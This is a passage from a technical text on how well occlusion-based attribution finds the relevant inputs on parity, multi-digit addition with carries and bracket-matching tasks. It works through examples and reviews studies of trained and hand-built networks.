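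A random bit differs from the original with probability 1/2, so k independent draws per position find a given position with probability 1 − 2^(−k) and all five with probability (1 − 2^(−k))^5. The chance of finding all five is 3 percent with one draw, 85 percent with five and 96 percent with seven. Flipping a bit instead of drawing it at random always finds its position in one run.

Averaging the output over both values of a bit always gives 1/2, so each bit scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version of this method called Prediction Difference Analysis, which weights each value by its probability given the rest of the input. These weights can make the scores differ between inputs. If two bits agree 80 percent of the time in the data, each bit scores 0.2 on 11 and 0.8 on 10, although the rule depends equally on both bits in each case.

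### Two flips cancel

Flipping any two bits of 10110 changes the number of 1s by two or not at all, so the parity stays the same. Flipping a block of bits together changes the answer only if the block has an odd number of bits. Setting a block to 0, or deleting it, changes the answer only if the block contains an odd number of 1s. Averaging over all the values a block could take still detects that the block matters, but gives every block a score of 1/2, whatever its size.

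Researchers occlude blocks because testing every token of a long prompt takes a lot of compute. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out partly by removing whole paragraphs first, then testing single sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This works when the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. On examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with several documents, the paragraph effects and the summed sentence effects had a correlation of 0.97.

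The assumption fails for parity, as the input 10110 shows when it is split into the blocks 10, 11 and 0. The effects of deleting single bits add up to 1, 2 and 0 in the three blocks, but deleting each whole block has effects of 1, 0 and 0. The block 11 contains two of the three bits whose individual deletion changes the answer, yet a search that kept only the block with the largest effect would discard it. The HotpotQA result is good evidence for prompts whose passages contribute separately, but not for prompts where the effect of one passage depends on another.

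No list of additive scores can avoid this. Each flip alone lowers f by 1, so additive scores predict that two flips lower it by 2, but two flips leave it unchanged. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies the same difficulty for products of bits, where the output is 1 only if every bit is 1. It conjectures that the smallest achievable total error over all deletion tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

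### Deletion curves

The deletion curve is a cumulative version of the usual removal test of an attribution. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) traces it to Samek and colleagues in 2015. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels first, plots the model's confidence after each step and measures the area under the curve. A small area counts as good because confidence fell early. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and puts the highest-scoring parts back first, so a large area counts as good.

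On parity, the deletion curve alternates between 0 and 1 if the tester removes bits by flipping them. For 10110, the probability of "odd" is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 after one to five flips, so the area, taken as the average height over the five steps, is 2/5. The area is the same for every order of the bits, so any ranking gets the same score as its reverse.

When removed bits are replaced with 0, the order of removal makes a difference, but not a meaningful one. Replacing a 0 changes nothing, and replacing a 1 reverses the answer. Flip occlusion gives all five bits the same score, so the software has to break the ties. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) allows any fixed rule, such as left to right or right to left.

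| Order of removal | Probability of "odd" after each step | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/5 |
| Right to left | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3/5 |

No order of these bits has an area below 1/5 or above 3/5. The same scores therefore get the best or the worst possible mark, depending on whether the software orders the bits left to right or right to left. The insertion curve also gives the two extremes, with an area of 4/5 for left to right and 2/5 for right to left.

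Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of tokens of every size if the best set of n tokens is always part of the best set of n + 1. They point out that this condition follows from the common, stronger assumption that the output is roughly a sum of separate contributions.

Parity doesn't meet the condition. If we keep some bits of 10110 and set the rest to 0, the kept set is good when the answer is still "odd". A good pair has one 1 and one 0, and a good set of four has all three 1s and one 0. A good set of three has either one 1 and both 0s or all three 1s. The first kind doesn't fit inside any good set of four, and the second contains no good pair. Good sets exist at every size, but no ranking produces one at every step, so the best insertion curve scores at most 4/5.

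### Estimating every score with few model calls

Computing leave-one-out values directly takes one model run per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out values of a prompt with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

Each token i has a weight w_i between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). At weights in between, the other positions attend to it less. The output φ is then a function of all the weights, and the leave-one-out value of token i is φ with w_i = 1 and every other weight at 0.

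The algorithm approximates φ near the full prompt with a Taylor series, a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. It can compute the constant and linear parts exactly. The higher-order parts have too many coefficients to list, so it estimates their contributions by moving all the weights at once in random directions and averaging the results without the extremes. Finally, it uses ordinary occlusion to test the tokens whose estimates are least certain.

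For a target accuracy ε and a fixed chance of failure, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If this would take more calls than there are tokens, their algorithm runs ordinary occlusion instead. With the constants in their proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1 percent chance of failure, that happens for prompts of up to about 19,500 tokens. Such constants are usually larger than necessary, though, and their experiment used only eight random directions at a time.

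The accuracy guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which comes from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. Gunn used it to predict how a model would have turned out if some training examples had been left out. Write ‖T_r‖ for the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of degree r, with T_r as a full table that has one entry for each ordered choice of r tokens. The assumption is that, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

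‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r,

where α must not grow with the length of the prompt. The error is then at most ε·α(4).

Exact parity violates this. Let the output be 1 for "even" and −1 for "odd", and let removing a 1 have the same effect as turning it into a 0. The simplest formula that agrees with the rule whenever every weight is 0 or 1 is

φ(w) = the product of (2w_i − 1) over the k ones in the string.

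Each factor is −1 while its token is present and 1 once it is gone. At the full prompt, the slope in each of the k weights is 2 or −2, so ‖T_1‖ = √(4k) = 2√k. Stability with r = 1 and B = 4 therefore requires α(4) to be at least 8√k. A random string has about n/2 ones, so this bound grows with length. The higher parts give larger bounds, since ‖T_r‖ = 2^r·√(C(k, r)/r!), where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the k ones. For 10110, the cubic part alone requires α(4) to be at least 209, although the values to be estimated are always 1 or −1.

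A real network might behave differently from the product when weights lie between 0 and 1, but stability would still fail. The degree-r part of one token's leave-one-out effect is a single entry of T_r, and the root of the sum of squares of these parts over all tokens is at most α(4)/4^r. Summing over r bounds the root of the sum of squares of the full leave-one-out effects by α(4)/3. On parity, k tokens each have an effect of size 2, so α(4) must be at least 6√k. In effect, stability rules out prompts in which many tokens each have a large effect alone, and on parity about half the tokens do.

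The leave-one-out values of the product are easy to compute because the product is linear in each weight separately, so the constant and linear parts give every value exactly. The algorithm would compute those parts correctly and then add noisy estimates of higher-order contributions whose true value is zero.

The assumption is more plausible for questions about documents, where the answer often depends on one or two passages. Liaw and colleagues tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on twelve passages, one of which contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect exactly and applied their method to the other eleven. The coefficients shrank over the four degrees they measured, as stability requires, but they left the most important passage out of this check. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that plain occlusion may be faster with only twelve passages.

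### Does occlusion fail on XOR?

Parity on two bits is XOR, which papers on explanation often cite as a case where importance scores fail. Whether occlusion fails too depends on what happens to the other bits when one is occluded.

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) gives the classic case of XOR on two independent fair bits. If we average over the second bit, the output is 1/2 whether the first is 0 or 1, so a score based on this average is zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does the calculation for three bits, replacing missing ones with fair coins. The expected output stays at 1/2 until all three are present, so adding one bit to an empty input changes nothing, while removing one from the full input moves the output by 1/2. Occlusion removes a token from the full input, so it detects the effect that adding a bit to an empty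 input misses. Shapley values average a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens, while occlusion uses only the subset that contains all of them.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes case-based feature importance, which runs both tests, shuffling either everything except one feature or that feature alone. One of its four categories is for cases where neither the feature nor the rest of the input is enough alone, but the two together are. Every bit of a parity string belongs in this category. But a shuffled input gives the right parity half the time by chance, so the cases would spread about evenly over all four categories. The importance score counts the cases where shuffling the feature alone makes the answer wrong, which on parity is half of them, as with one random bit.

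Two papers also disagree about whether occlusion accounts for interactions between inputs. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists single-token occlusion among methods "without interaction". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that a token's score includes every interaction term involving that token. The two papers expand the function around different points. The second starts from an input with all tokens replaced, which makes the interaction visible. For example, XOR can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. On the input 11, replacing the first 1 with 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the first token's score is −1, the sum of 1 from x₁ and −2 from the interaction.

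Integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline input, does lose this information. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that, with 00 as the baseline, the method gives 00 and 11 identical attributions. Occlusion that replaces a bit with 0 gives each bit a score of 0 on 00 and −1 on 11.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) trained small transformers and convolutional networks on logic gates with added irrelevant inputs, then tested whether 14 attribution methods scored the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones. All the methods performed poorly when XOR gates were present, even on models with perfect test accuracy. Feature permutation, the method closest to occlusion, ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in about 35 percent of samples, averaged over all the gate types.

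Part of this may come from the replacement, since feature permutation takes a value from another example, and for bits that value is often the same as the original. The definition of XOR also matters. Schwenke and Atzmueller count XOR as true when exactly one bit is 1, which differs from parity once there are three or more bits. With four bits, no single flip changes the answer on 5 of the 16 possible inputs, including 1110, so even exhaustive occlusion finds nothing on them.

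They also argue that explaining an n-input XOR requires scores for groups of n inputs. This is right if the aim is to reconstruct the rule. The five equal scores for 10110 show that each bit matters, but not that flipping two bits leaves the answer unchanged. A rule that checks whether the string is exactly 10110 would give the same five scores, but flipping a second bit would never restore the answer.

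## Addition with carries

Parity has a single answer that every bit can change, whereas a sum has several output digits, and an input digit may affect only one of them. Which output digits it affects depends on the carries, so the same input digit can be necessary for a given output digit in one sum and irrelevant to it in another.

### The carry rule

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and write a_i and b_i for the two digits in column i. Let c_i be the carry that comes into the column, with c_0 = 0. Then

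output digit i = the last digit of a_i + b_i + c_i

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i ≥ 10, or if a_i + b_i = 9 and c_i = 1; otherwise 0.

If we allow leading zeros, the sum of two n-digit numbers has n + 1 digits, and the leading digit is the final carry, c_n.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, sort columns into three classes by the sum of their digits. A column that sums to 8 or less never sends a carry, one that sums to 10 or more always does, and one that sums to 9 sends one only if it receives one. To find the carry into a column, we can look to its right for the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9. With random digits, that column is usually close by. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the chance that w columns in a row all sum to 9 is 10^(−w), as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out.

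An output digit does not depend on input digits in higher columns. Both input digits in its own column are necessary on every input, because changing either one alone always changes the last digit of the column's total. A digit in a lower column affects the output digit only through the carry. Changing that digit alone changes the output digit only if it switches the lower column's outgoing carry and the two digits in each column in between sum to 9.

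Every digit in columns 0 to i is useful for output digit i, but a digit far to the right is rarely necessary. A digit five columns to the right of the target can affect it only if each of the four columns in between sums to 9, which happens in one out of 10,000 random sums.

Carries complicate explanations of single output digits, but not of the whole sum. Changing any one input digit changes the sum, so every input digit is necessary, as every bit is in parity. If f is the numerical value of the sum, the scores are also additive. For 47 + 38, replacing each digit in turn with 0 gives scores of 40, 7, 30 and 8, which add up to 85.

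### Which replacements show a carry

Suppose the target is the tens digit of 47 + 38 = 85. It is 8 because 4 + 3 = 7 and the units carry 1. If we replace the 7 with another digit, the carry disappears only when the new digit plus 8 is below 10, which is true only for 0 and 1. A random replacement therefore changes the tens digit in 2 of 9 cases. For the 8 in 38, three replacements (0, 1 and 2) change the tens digit, and for the 4 or the 3, all nine do.

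All four digits are necessary, and exhaustive occlusion finds them all. With one random replacement per digit, the chance of finding all four is 2/27, about 7 percent. Finding the digit 7 with 95 percent probability takes twelve independent draws.

Replacing each digit with 0 would have worked on this sum, but it fails on 42 + 35 = 77. The units digits produce no carry there, and lowering a digit can't create one, so replacing either with 0 doesn't show that the tens digit of the answer depends on them. Replacing either with 9 does, since 49 + 35 = 84 and 42 + 39 = 81. But replacement with 9 fails on 47 + 38, where the units digits already produce a carry and raising a digit can't remove it.

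Trying both 0 and 9 as replacements solves the problem. If any replacement switches a carry on, 9 does too, and if any replacement switches it off, 0 does too. In the target's own column, any different digit changes the target, and at least one of 0 and 9 is different. So on a model that computes the rule, these two replacements flag exactly the same digits as all nine possible replacements. A ten-digit input needs at most 20 extra runs instead of 90.

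Averaging over all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, gives the following recall for the tens digit.

| Replacement | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| One random other digit | 0.72 |
| Both 0 and 9 | 0.995 |
| All nine other digits | 0.995 |

The last half a percent comes from sums such as 40 + 30, where both units digits are 0. Raising only one of them, even to 9, gives no carry, but raising both to 5 does. Both digits are therefore relevant, although replacing one at a time doesn't show this.

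Precision is 1 in every row, but deleting digits can lower it. In 40 + 35, the 0 rules out a carry from the units, so the 5 is irrelevant to the tens digit of the sum. Deleting the 5 still changes that digit from 7 to 4, because the 3 moves into the units column and the sum becomes 40 + 3 = 43.

### How one digit can change the whole answer

In 999 + 1, written as 999 + 001, replacing the 1 with 0 changes every output digit, but the other eight replacements change only the last digit. Putting a 5 there, for example, gives 1004 instead of 1000. Replacing the last 9 in 999 can also change every output digit, and this effect is easier to detect because all nine replacements produce it.

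This sum also tests precision, which parity couldn't do. If the target is the leading 1, the relevant digits are the three 9s and the 1 in 001. The two zeros are irrelevant, because keeping a digit at its lowest value can't help guarantee a carry. Exhaustive occlusion flags the four relevant digits and neither zero, so recall and precision are both 1.

When a model writes its answer from left to right, an experimenter explaining a later output digit must also choose whether to keep the digits already written or have the model generate the whole answer again. If occlusion changes the 1 in 001 to a 0, keeping the old leading digit means the model has to continue "999 + 000 = 1". The correct answer doesn't start with 1, so the rule doesn't specify what should follow. Generating the whole answer again avoids this problem.

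### 99 + 99

The leading 1 of 99 + 99 = 198 is overdetermined. Replacing a tens digit with 0 gives 108, and replacing a units digit gives 189. No single replacement can bring the sum below 100, so exhaustive occlusion gives all four digits a score of zero.

But all four digits are relevant. The two tens digits are a sufficient set, because 90 + 90 is above 100. Either tens digit together with both units digits is also sufficient, because 99 + 09 = 108. These three sets are minimal and together include every digit, but no digit belongs to all three. Shapley values can give credit to all four digits.

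| Target in 198 | Relevant digits | Digits that exhaustive occlusion flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Units digit 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole sum | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Checking only whether the whole answer changed would give perfect recall on this input, because the answer changes each time, though only in its last two digits. Occlusion detects the effect of the two units digits on the tens digit only when 0 is among the replacements, since any other digit added to 9 still gives a carry.

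Complete failures like this are uncommon. Exhaustive occlusion identifies no input digits as relevant to the leading digit in 100 of the 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers. In 45 of these pairs, both tens digits are 9 and the units digits produce a carry. In the other 55, both tens digits are 0 and the units digits don't produce a carry, as in 04 + 03. Partial failures are more frequent. In 95 + 15 = 110, for example, only the 9 is necessary for the leading 1, though all four digits are relevant. Over all pairs, average recall for the leading digit is 0.87.

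### An early test on trained networks

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested occlusion on LSTMs trained to add or subtract. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Each step held one random number in one of two slots, and the slot showed whether the network should use the number. Two numbers in each sequence were marked for use. The network had to output their sum or, in a separate task, the first minus the second.

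The networks were as small as possible. Each had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters, according to a companion chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019). For each task the researchers trained 50 networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, so the networks had learned the tasks almost perfectly.

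Occlusion set one step at a time to zero and used the change in the output as that step's score. If a missing number counts as 0, the scores for addition should equal the two marked numbers. For subtraction, the second score should be the second number with its sign reversed. All other steps should score zero.

| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with first number | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
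| Correlation of score with second number | 0.9999 | −0.690 (ideal: −1) |
| Share of total score on the two marked steps | 99.8% | 25.4% |

Occlusion was nearly perfect on addition and poor on subtraction. Spreading its scores evenly over 13 or 14 steps would have given the two marked steps about 15 percent, so the 25.4 percent they received on subtraction is not much better. The chapter reports the same figures for occlusion as the paper, so it is not an independent replication. Multiplying each input by the output's slope passed both tasks, as did one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

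Arras and colleagues think the replacement is probably the cause. In training, the network always saw two marked numbers, so a sequence with only one is unlike anything it has learned to handle, which they call an "out-of-sample" effect. This explains errors at the two marked steps, but about three quarters of the score fell on other steps, and setting one of those to zero leaves both marked numbers in place. The explanation can be extended to these steps, because a step with zeros in both slots never occurred in training. Replacing each number with another from the same range would test this, since every altered sequence would be a normal input.

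The addition networks received the same unfamiliar inputs and still gave good scores. Order doesn't matter in addition, so a network can total the marked slot, and a zero doesn't change the total. For subtraction, it has to keep track of which marked number came first. That may well explain the difference, but addition had positive and negative inputs while subtraction had only positive ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

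The usual removal test, which is nearly circular for occlusion, did not reveal this weakness. On film reviews, removing the top-scoring words from occlusion reduced accuracy at least as much as removing those from any other method.

Neither arithmetic task involves carries, because each number is a single real value, not a row of digits. Changing either of the two marked numbers always changes the correct result. The experiment is therefore informative about bad replacements, but not about sums like 99 + 99, where no right replacement exists.

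### Which digits trained transformers combine

Most research on transformers that add digit by digit is about their internal parts. It is still relevant to occlusion, because an input digit can affect an output digit only if the network passes information from one to the other.

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analysed a model with one layer and three attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The model writes the leading digit first, so it can't work from the units upwards as people do. For a middle digit of the answer, one head reads the digit's own column and the other two read the next two columns to the right. On sums without carries, replacing the activity of the head that reads the digit's own column with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

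Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100 but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where the thousands digit depends on the units. The model has high loss on sums like 445 + 555. Occlusion should give the units digits a score close to zero for this model's thousands digit. That score would disagree with the answer key but describe the model correctly. An experimenter who used only random sums could easily miss the problem, since a one-layer model that Quirke and colleagues trained to reproduce this result still got almost 99 percent of its sums right.

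*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) still gives the three-column account, in which a transformer needs to operate on three digit pairs to calculate an answer digit accurately. Under the carry rule, three pairs are too few whenever the two lower columns both sum to 9.

A network with a second layer can do better. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studies two-layer models that add three-digit numbers with perfect accuracy. The first layer adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determines which columns need a carry, and the final feed-forward part of the network, which processes each position separately, adds the carries.

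Kruthoff tested this division of labour by disabling parts of the models. Without the final feed-forward part, the models still got 90 to 96 percent of digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carry, accuracy fell to 14 percent or less, and nearly all the errors were too low by exactly one. With the more important attention head in the second layer disabled, digits that needed a carry stayed correct, but the models also added a carry to many digits that didn't need one. For the tens digit in sums without carries, 69 percent of the answers were too high by one.

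### When no single part is necessary

Quirke and colleagues also moved to two layers, which let their models handle long chains of carries, such as 55555 + 44445 = 100000. These chains are so rare in random data that the researchers adjusted 60 percent of the training examples to include more hard cases. Their July 2026 revision, retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describes 46 models that add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned.

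They ran their most detailed causal tests on four of the accurate models. They analyzed nodes, where a node is the work of one attention head or one feed-forward layer at one token position. They report that several nodes deliver the carry to the output digit and that no single node is necessary for this. However, an appendix describes two nodes in a five-digit model as necessary for working out whether the tens column sends a carry. The redundancy may therefore lie mainly in how the carry reaches the output, not in every step that produces it.

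The clearest measurements concern borrowing, subtraction's counterpart to carrying. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, three heads deliver the borrow. Replacing the activity of all three with their activity on another problem changed the output digit every time, while replacing that of any one head did almost nothing. The researchers had first mapped the network by disabling one node at a time, which missed these heads because each was redundant. Adding back about ten missed nodes restored subtraction accuracy to at least 94 percent. In an eight-digit model, a single head delivered the borrow, so the redundancy isn't universal. Each of these results comes from one trained model.

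Mueller warned about this pattern, in which ablation misses parts that can substitute for one another. This redundancy doesn't impair occlusion of the input. Changing the 7 in 47 + 38 to a 0 changes what every route transmits, so the output changes even if disabling any one route would have no effect. An input digit can therefore be necessary even when no single node that transmits its influence is. Conversely, occlusion would miss all four digits in 99 + 99 even if the network had only one route for the carry.

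These models have about ten million parameters and only do arithmetic. Quirke and colleagues don't claim their findings apply to large language models, where researchers understand carries less well. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for separate digits in language models and tests whether altering the units group also passes a carry to the tens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has yet found a mechanism in a language model that both changes an output digit and correctly updates the resulting carry.

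Errors provide further evidence about how language models carry. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested leading models from 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Many of the mistakes, including most of Claude Opus 4.1's, were what they call close carries, where a model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. Another common error was to misalign the two numbers. Together, the two kinds account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Close-carry errors seem to occur roughly independently, with some probability p in each column that sums to 9 or 10, so the probability that a sum with n such columns has no close-carry errors is about (1 − p)^n.

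For occlusion, this is another reason to prefer 0 and 9 as replacements. They usually move the column's sum well away from the boundary between 9 and 10, so the model is less likely to make a mistake on the altered sum. Replacing the 2 in 42 + 35 with 9 makes the units sum to 14, whereas a 5 would make them sum to exactly 10. In 999 + 1, however, only replacing the 1 with 0 removes the carry, and that leaves three columns in a row that each sum to 9.

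## Bracket matching and hand-built networks

Bracket tasks come in two forms, and occlusion has different problems on each. In one, a model reads a complete string and decides whether it is balanced, which depends on the whole string. In the other, it reads the beginning of a string and predicts which type of closing bracket must come next, which depends on the last bracket still open.

### Balanced strings of length 8

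With one type of bracket, there are 256 strings of length 8, and 14 of them are balanced. A balanced string must have four brackets of each kind, and 70 strings do. Some of these are unbalanced because the running count, opening brackets minus closing brackets, falls below zero. Flipping every bracket in such a string up to and including the one where the count first reaches −1 gives a string with five opening and three closing brackets. Every string with five opening and three closing brackets arises this way exactly once, because its count must reach 1 at some point. There are 56 of these, which leaves 70 − 56 = 14 balanced strings.

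All eight positions in a balanced string are necessary, because flipping any bracket changes the final count from 0 to 2 or −2 and unbalances the string.

An unbalanced string has a necessary position only if one flip can balance it, so its final count must be 2 or −2. If the final count is 2, the flip must turn an opening bracket into a closing one. This lowers the count from that point on, so it can't balance a string whose count already falls below zero. If the count never falls below zero, a balancing flip always exists. The count stays at 2 or more after the last bracket that takes it from 1 to 2, so flipping that bracket, or any later opening bracket, balances the string.

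The same flipping trick works for counting these strings. Of the 56 strings that end at 2, those whose count falls below zero correspond to the C(8, 2) = 28 strings with six opening and two closing brackets. One flip can repair the other 28. Reversing each of these 28 and flipping every bracket gives the repairable strings that end at −2, so there are also 28 of those.

Of the 242 unbalanced strings, 56 have a necessary position. The other 186, or 77 percent, get a score of zero for every bracket. One example is `())(()()`, which has four brackets of each kind, so flipping any one makes the counts unequal.

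On the 56 repairable strings, occlusion finds every relevant bracket. In a string that ends at 2, the part starting with the last step from 1 to 2 has one more opening bracket than closing brackets. The end of a balanced string never has more opening than closing brackets, so any repair, however many brackets it changes, must flip one of the opening brackets in this part. Flipping any one of them is enough to repair the string, so every relevant bracket is necessary. Recall is 1 on 70 strings and 0 on the other 186.

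| Replacement | Recall on the 14 balanced strings | Recall on the 56 repairable strings | Recall on the other 186 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bracket | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Always an opening bracket | ½ | 1 on half of them, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.14 |
| Deletion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Deleting one bracket from an unbalanced string of length 8 never changes the verdict, even when flipping one would balance the string. Deletion leaves seven brackets, and a balanced string has an even length.

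The imbalance grows with length. For strings of length 20, the same calculation gives 16,796 balanced strings and 83,980 repairable ones out of more than a million, so about 92 percent of the unbalanced strings get an all-zero explanation.

These averages weight every string equally, but some strings may be more common than others in a real test set. If half the test strings of length 8 are balanced and the rest are random unbalanced ones, the average recall of flip occlusion rises from 0.27 to 0.62. If the unbalanced strings are instead made by changing one bracket in a balanced string, the average recall is 1, because changing that bracket back always restores the balance. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, make their unbalanced strings this way, although with two types of bracket. This method is sensible for training a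 classifier because it makes the two classes hard to tell apart, but it also removes the cases where occlusion fails.

### Eight opening brackets

Occlusion gives every bracket in the string `((((((((` a score of zero. Its final count is 8, the highest that eight brackets can reach, and flipping one bracket leaves a count of 6, so the string is still unbalanced. Balancing it takes four flips, and there are 14 ways to choose them, one for each balanced string of eight brackets.

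Seven of the eight brackets are relevant. Each set of four flips is a minimal way to change the answer, and every position from the second to the eighth appears in at least one of these sets because it is a closing bracket in some balanced string. The first position appears in none of them, because a balanced string has to start with an opening bracket. The last bracket is a sufficient set by itself, since no balanced string ends with an opening bracket.

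By Chockler and Halpern's definition, each relevant bracket has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because three others have to change before the verdict depends on it.

If a model output the final count instead, occlusion would give all eight brackets nonzero scores, because flipping any bracket changes that count by 2. But the final count doesn't determine whether a string is balanced. For example, `())(()()` has a final count of 0 but is unbalanced.

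### Predicting the next closing bracket

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, used the other form of the task. They gave LSTMs the beginning of a string with square and curly brackets and had them predict the type of the next closing bracket. After `{ [ { } ] [`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `]`, because the last open bracket is `[`. The first `{` matters only once that square bracket has closed. The four brackets in between no longer affect any prediction.

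This task needs no unbalanced examples. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a version of it because unbalanced strings are hard to design without allowing shortcuts. In that version, the model marks every token that could legally come next, including the end of the string. A model that always marks these correctly can also decide whether a string is balanced, by checking that each token was legal where it appeared.

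The usual answer key contains one bracket, the last one still open, which *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) calls the stack top. Whether this key agrees with the definitions of necessity and relevance depends on which inputs are allowed. In `[()`, the last open bracket is `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. Replacing the `[` with `(` changes the answer to `)`. So does replacing the `)` with `(`, because `[((` is also a valid beginning and its next closing bracket must be `)`. If all valid beginnings are allowed, exhaustive occlusion flags both `[` and `)`.

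The usual answer key is right if the pattern of opening and closing brackets stays fixed and only their types can vary. The last unclosed bracket is then sufficient by itself to determine the answer, and it is the only relevant token. Replacing it with the other type always changes the answer, so occlusion can reach a recall and precision of 1.

Deletion can miss even this single token. Deleting the last bracket of `((` leaves `(`, and the answer is `)` either way. Deletion can also flag a bracket outside the key, since deleting the `)` from `[()` changes the answer from `]` to `)`.

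Sennhauser and Berwick did check what their trained networks stored, though they did not test attributions. They tried to recover the type of an earlier bracket from the network's memory. For the fourth-to-last bracket, the error was below 1.8 percent if it was still open and 33 percent if it had closed, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that the networks mostly kept the brackets that could still matter, though information can be present in a network's memory without affecting its answer.

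### Hao's four networks

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) describes the early experiment that comes closest to testing whether occlusion finds the right tokens. Hao set the LSTMs' weights by hand instead of training them, so that they solved their tasks perfectly and by a known procedure.

The tests used three tasks and four networks. In the counting task, the network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. In the subsequence task, it decides whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. For example, acb contains ab. Two networks solve this task, one with counters and one that imitates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. In the bracket task, strings contain two types of bracket, and the network predicts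 the next closing bracket, or "None" if no bracket is open.

Hao compared five attribution methods: occlusion, saliency (the slope of the output with respect to the input), slope times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Each method produced a heatmap, which colours each symbol in the string by its score. The task rules determined what the heatmaps should show. In the counting task, each a should count for "more a's" and each b against it. In the subsequence task, the letters that form one of the four pairs should stand out. In the bracket task, the last open bracket should stand out.

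Only slope times input and integrated gradients produced heatmaps that fully met Hao's expectations on the counting task, and no method fully met them anywhere else.

Occlusion came close on the counting task, giving a's and b's the right signs but unequal sizes. The network adds a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracts it for each b. Its score for "more a's" is the tanh of the counter, a curve that is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. If the amount is 0.76, removing an a from aaabb lowers the score by 0.64, while removing a b raises it by only 0.27 because the curve is flatter there. With ten a's and no b's, removing one a changes the score by about 0.000002, and Hao's heatmaps show changes that small as zero.

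The network's score for the other answer is a constant, so all five methods gave blank heatmaps when Hao chose that score as the target. Blank heatmaps are correct for that score but misleading about the answer, which comes from comparing the two scores. Explaining the difference between the two scores would have avoided the problem.

### Two a's and one b

In aacb, the b can form the pair ab with either a. Occlusion on the counter network gives both a's a score of zero because the pair survives when only one of them is removed, a small example of overdetermination. The minimal sufficient sets are the first a with the b and the second a with the b, so the b is necessary, the a's are relevant but not necessary, and the c is irrelevant. Occlusion finds only the b out of the three relevant symbols, a recall of 1/3.

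Hao expected every letter that forms a pair to stand out, which for this string means all three relevant letters.

The automaton network gives the same answer as the counter network on every string, but its heatmap for `aacb` is different. Occlusion gives a score of zero to the first `a` and positive scores to the second `a`, the `c` and the `b`. It now detects one of the `a`'s, but it also highlights the irrelevant `c`.

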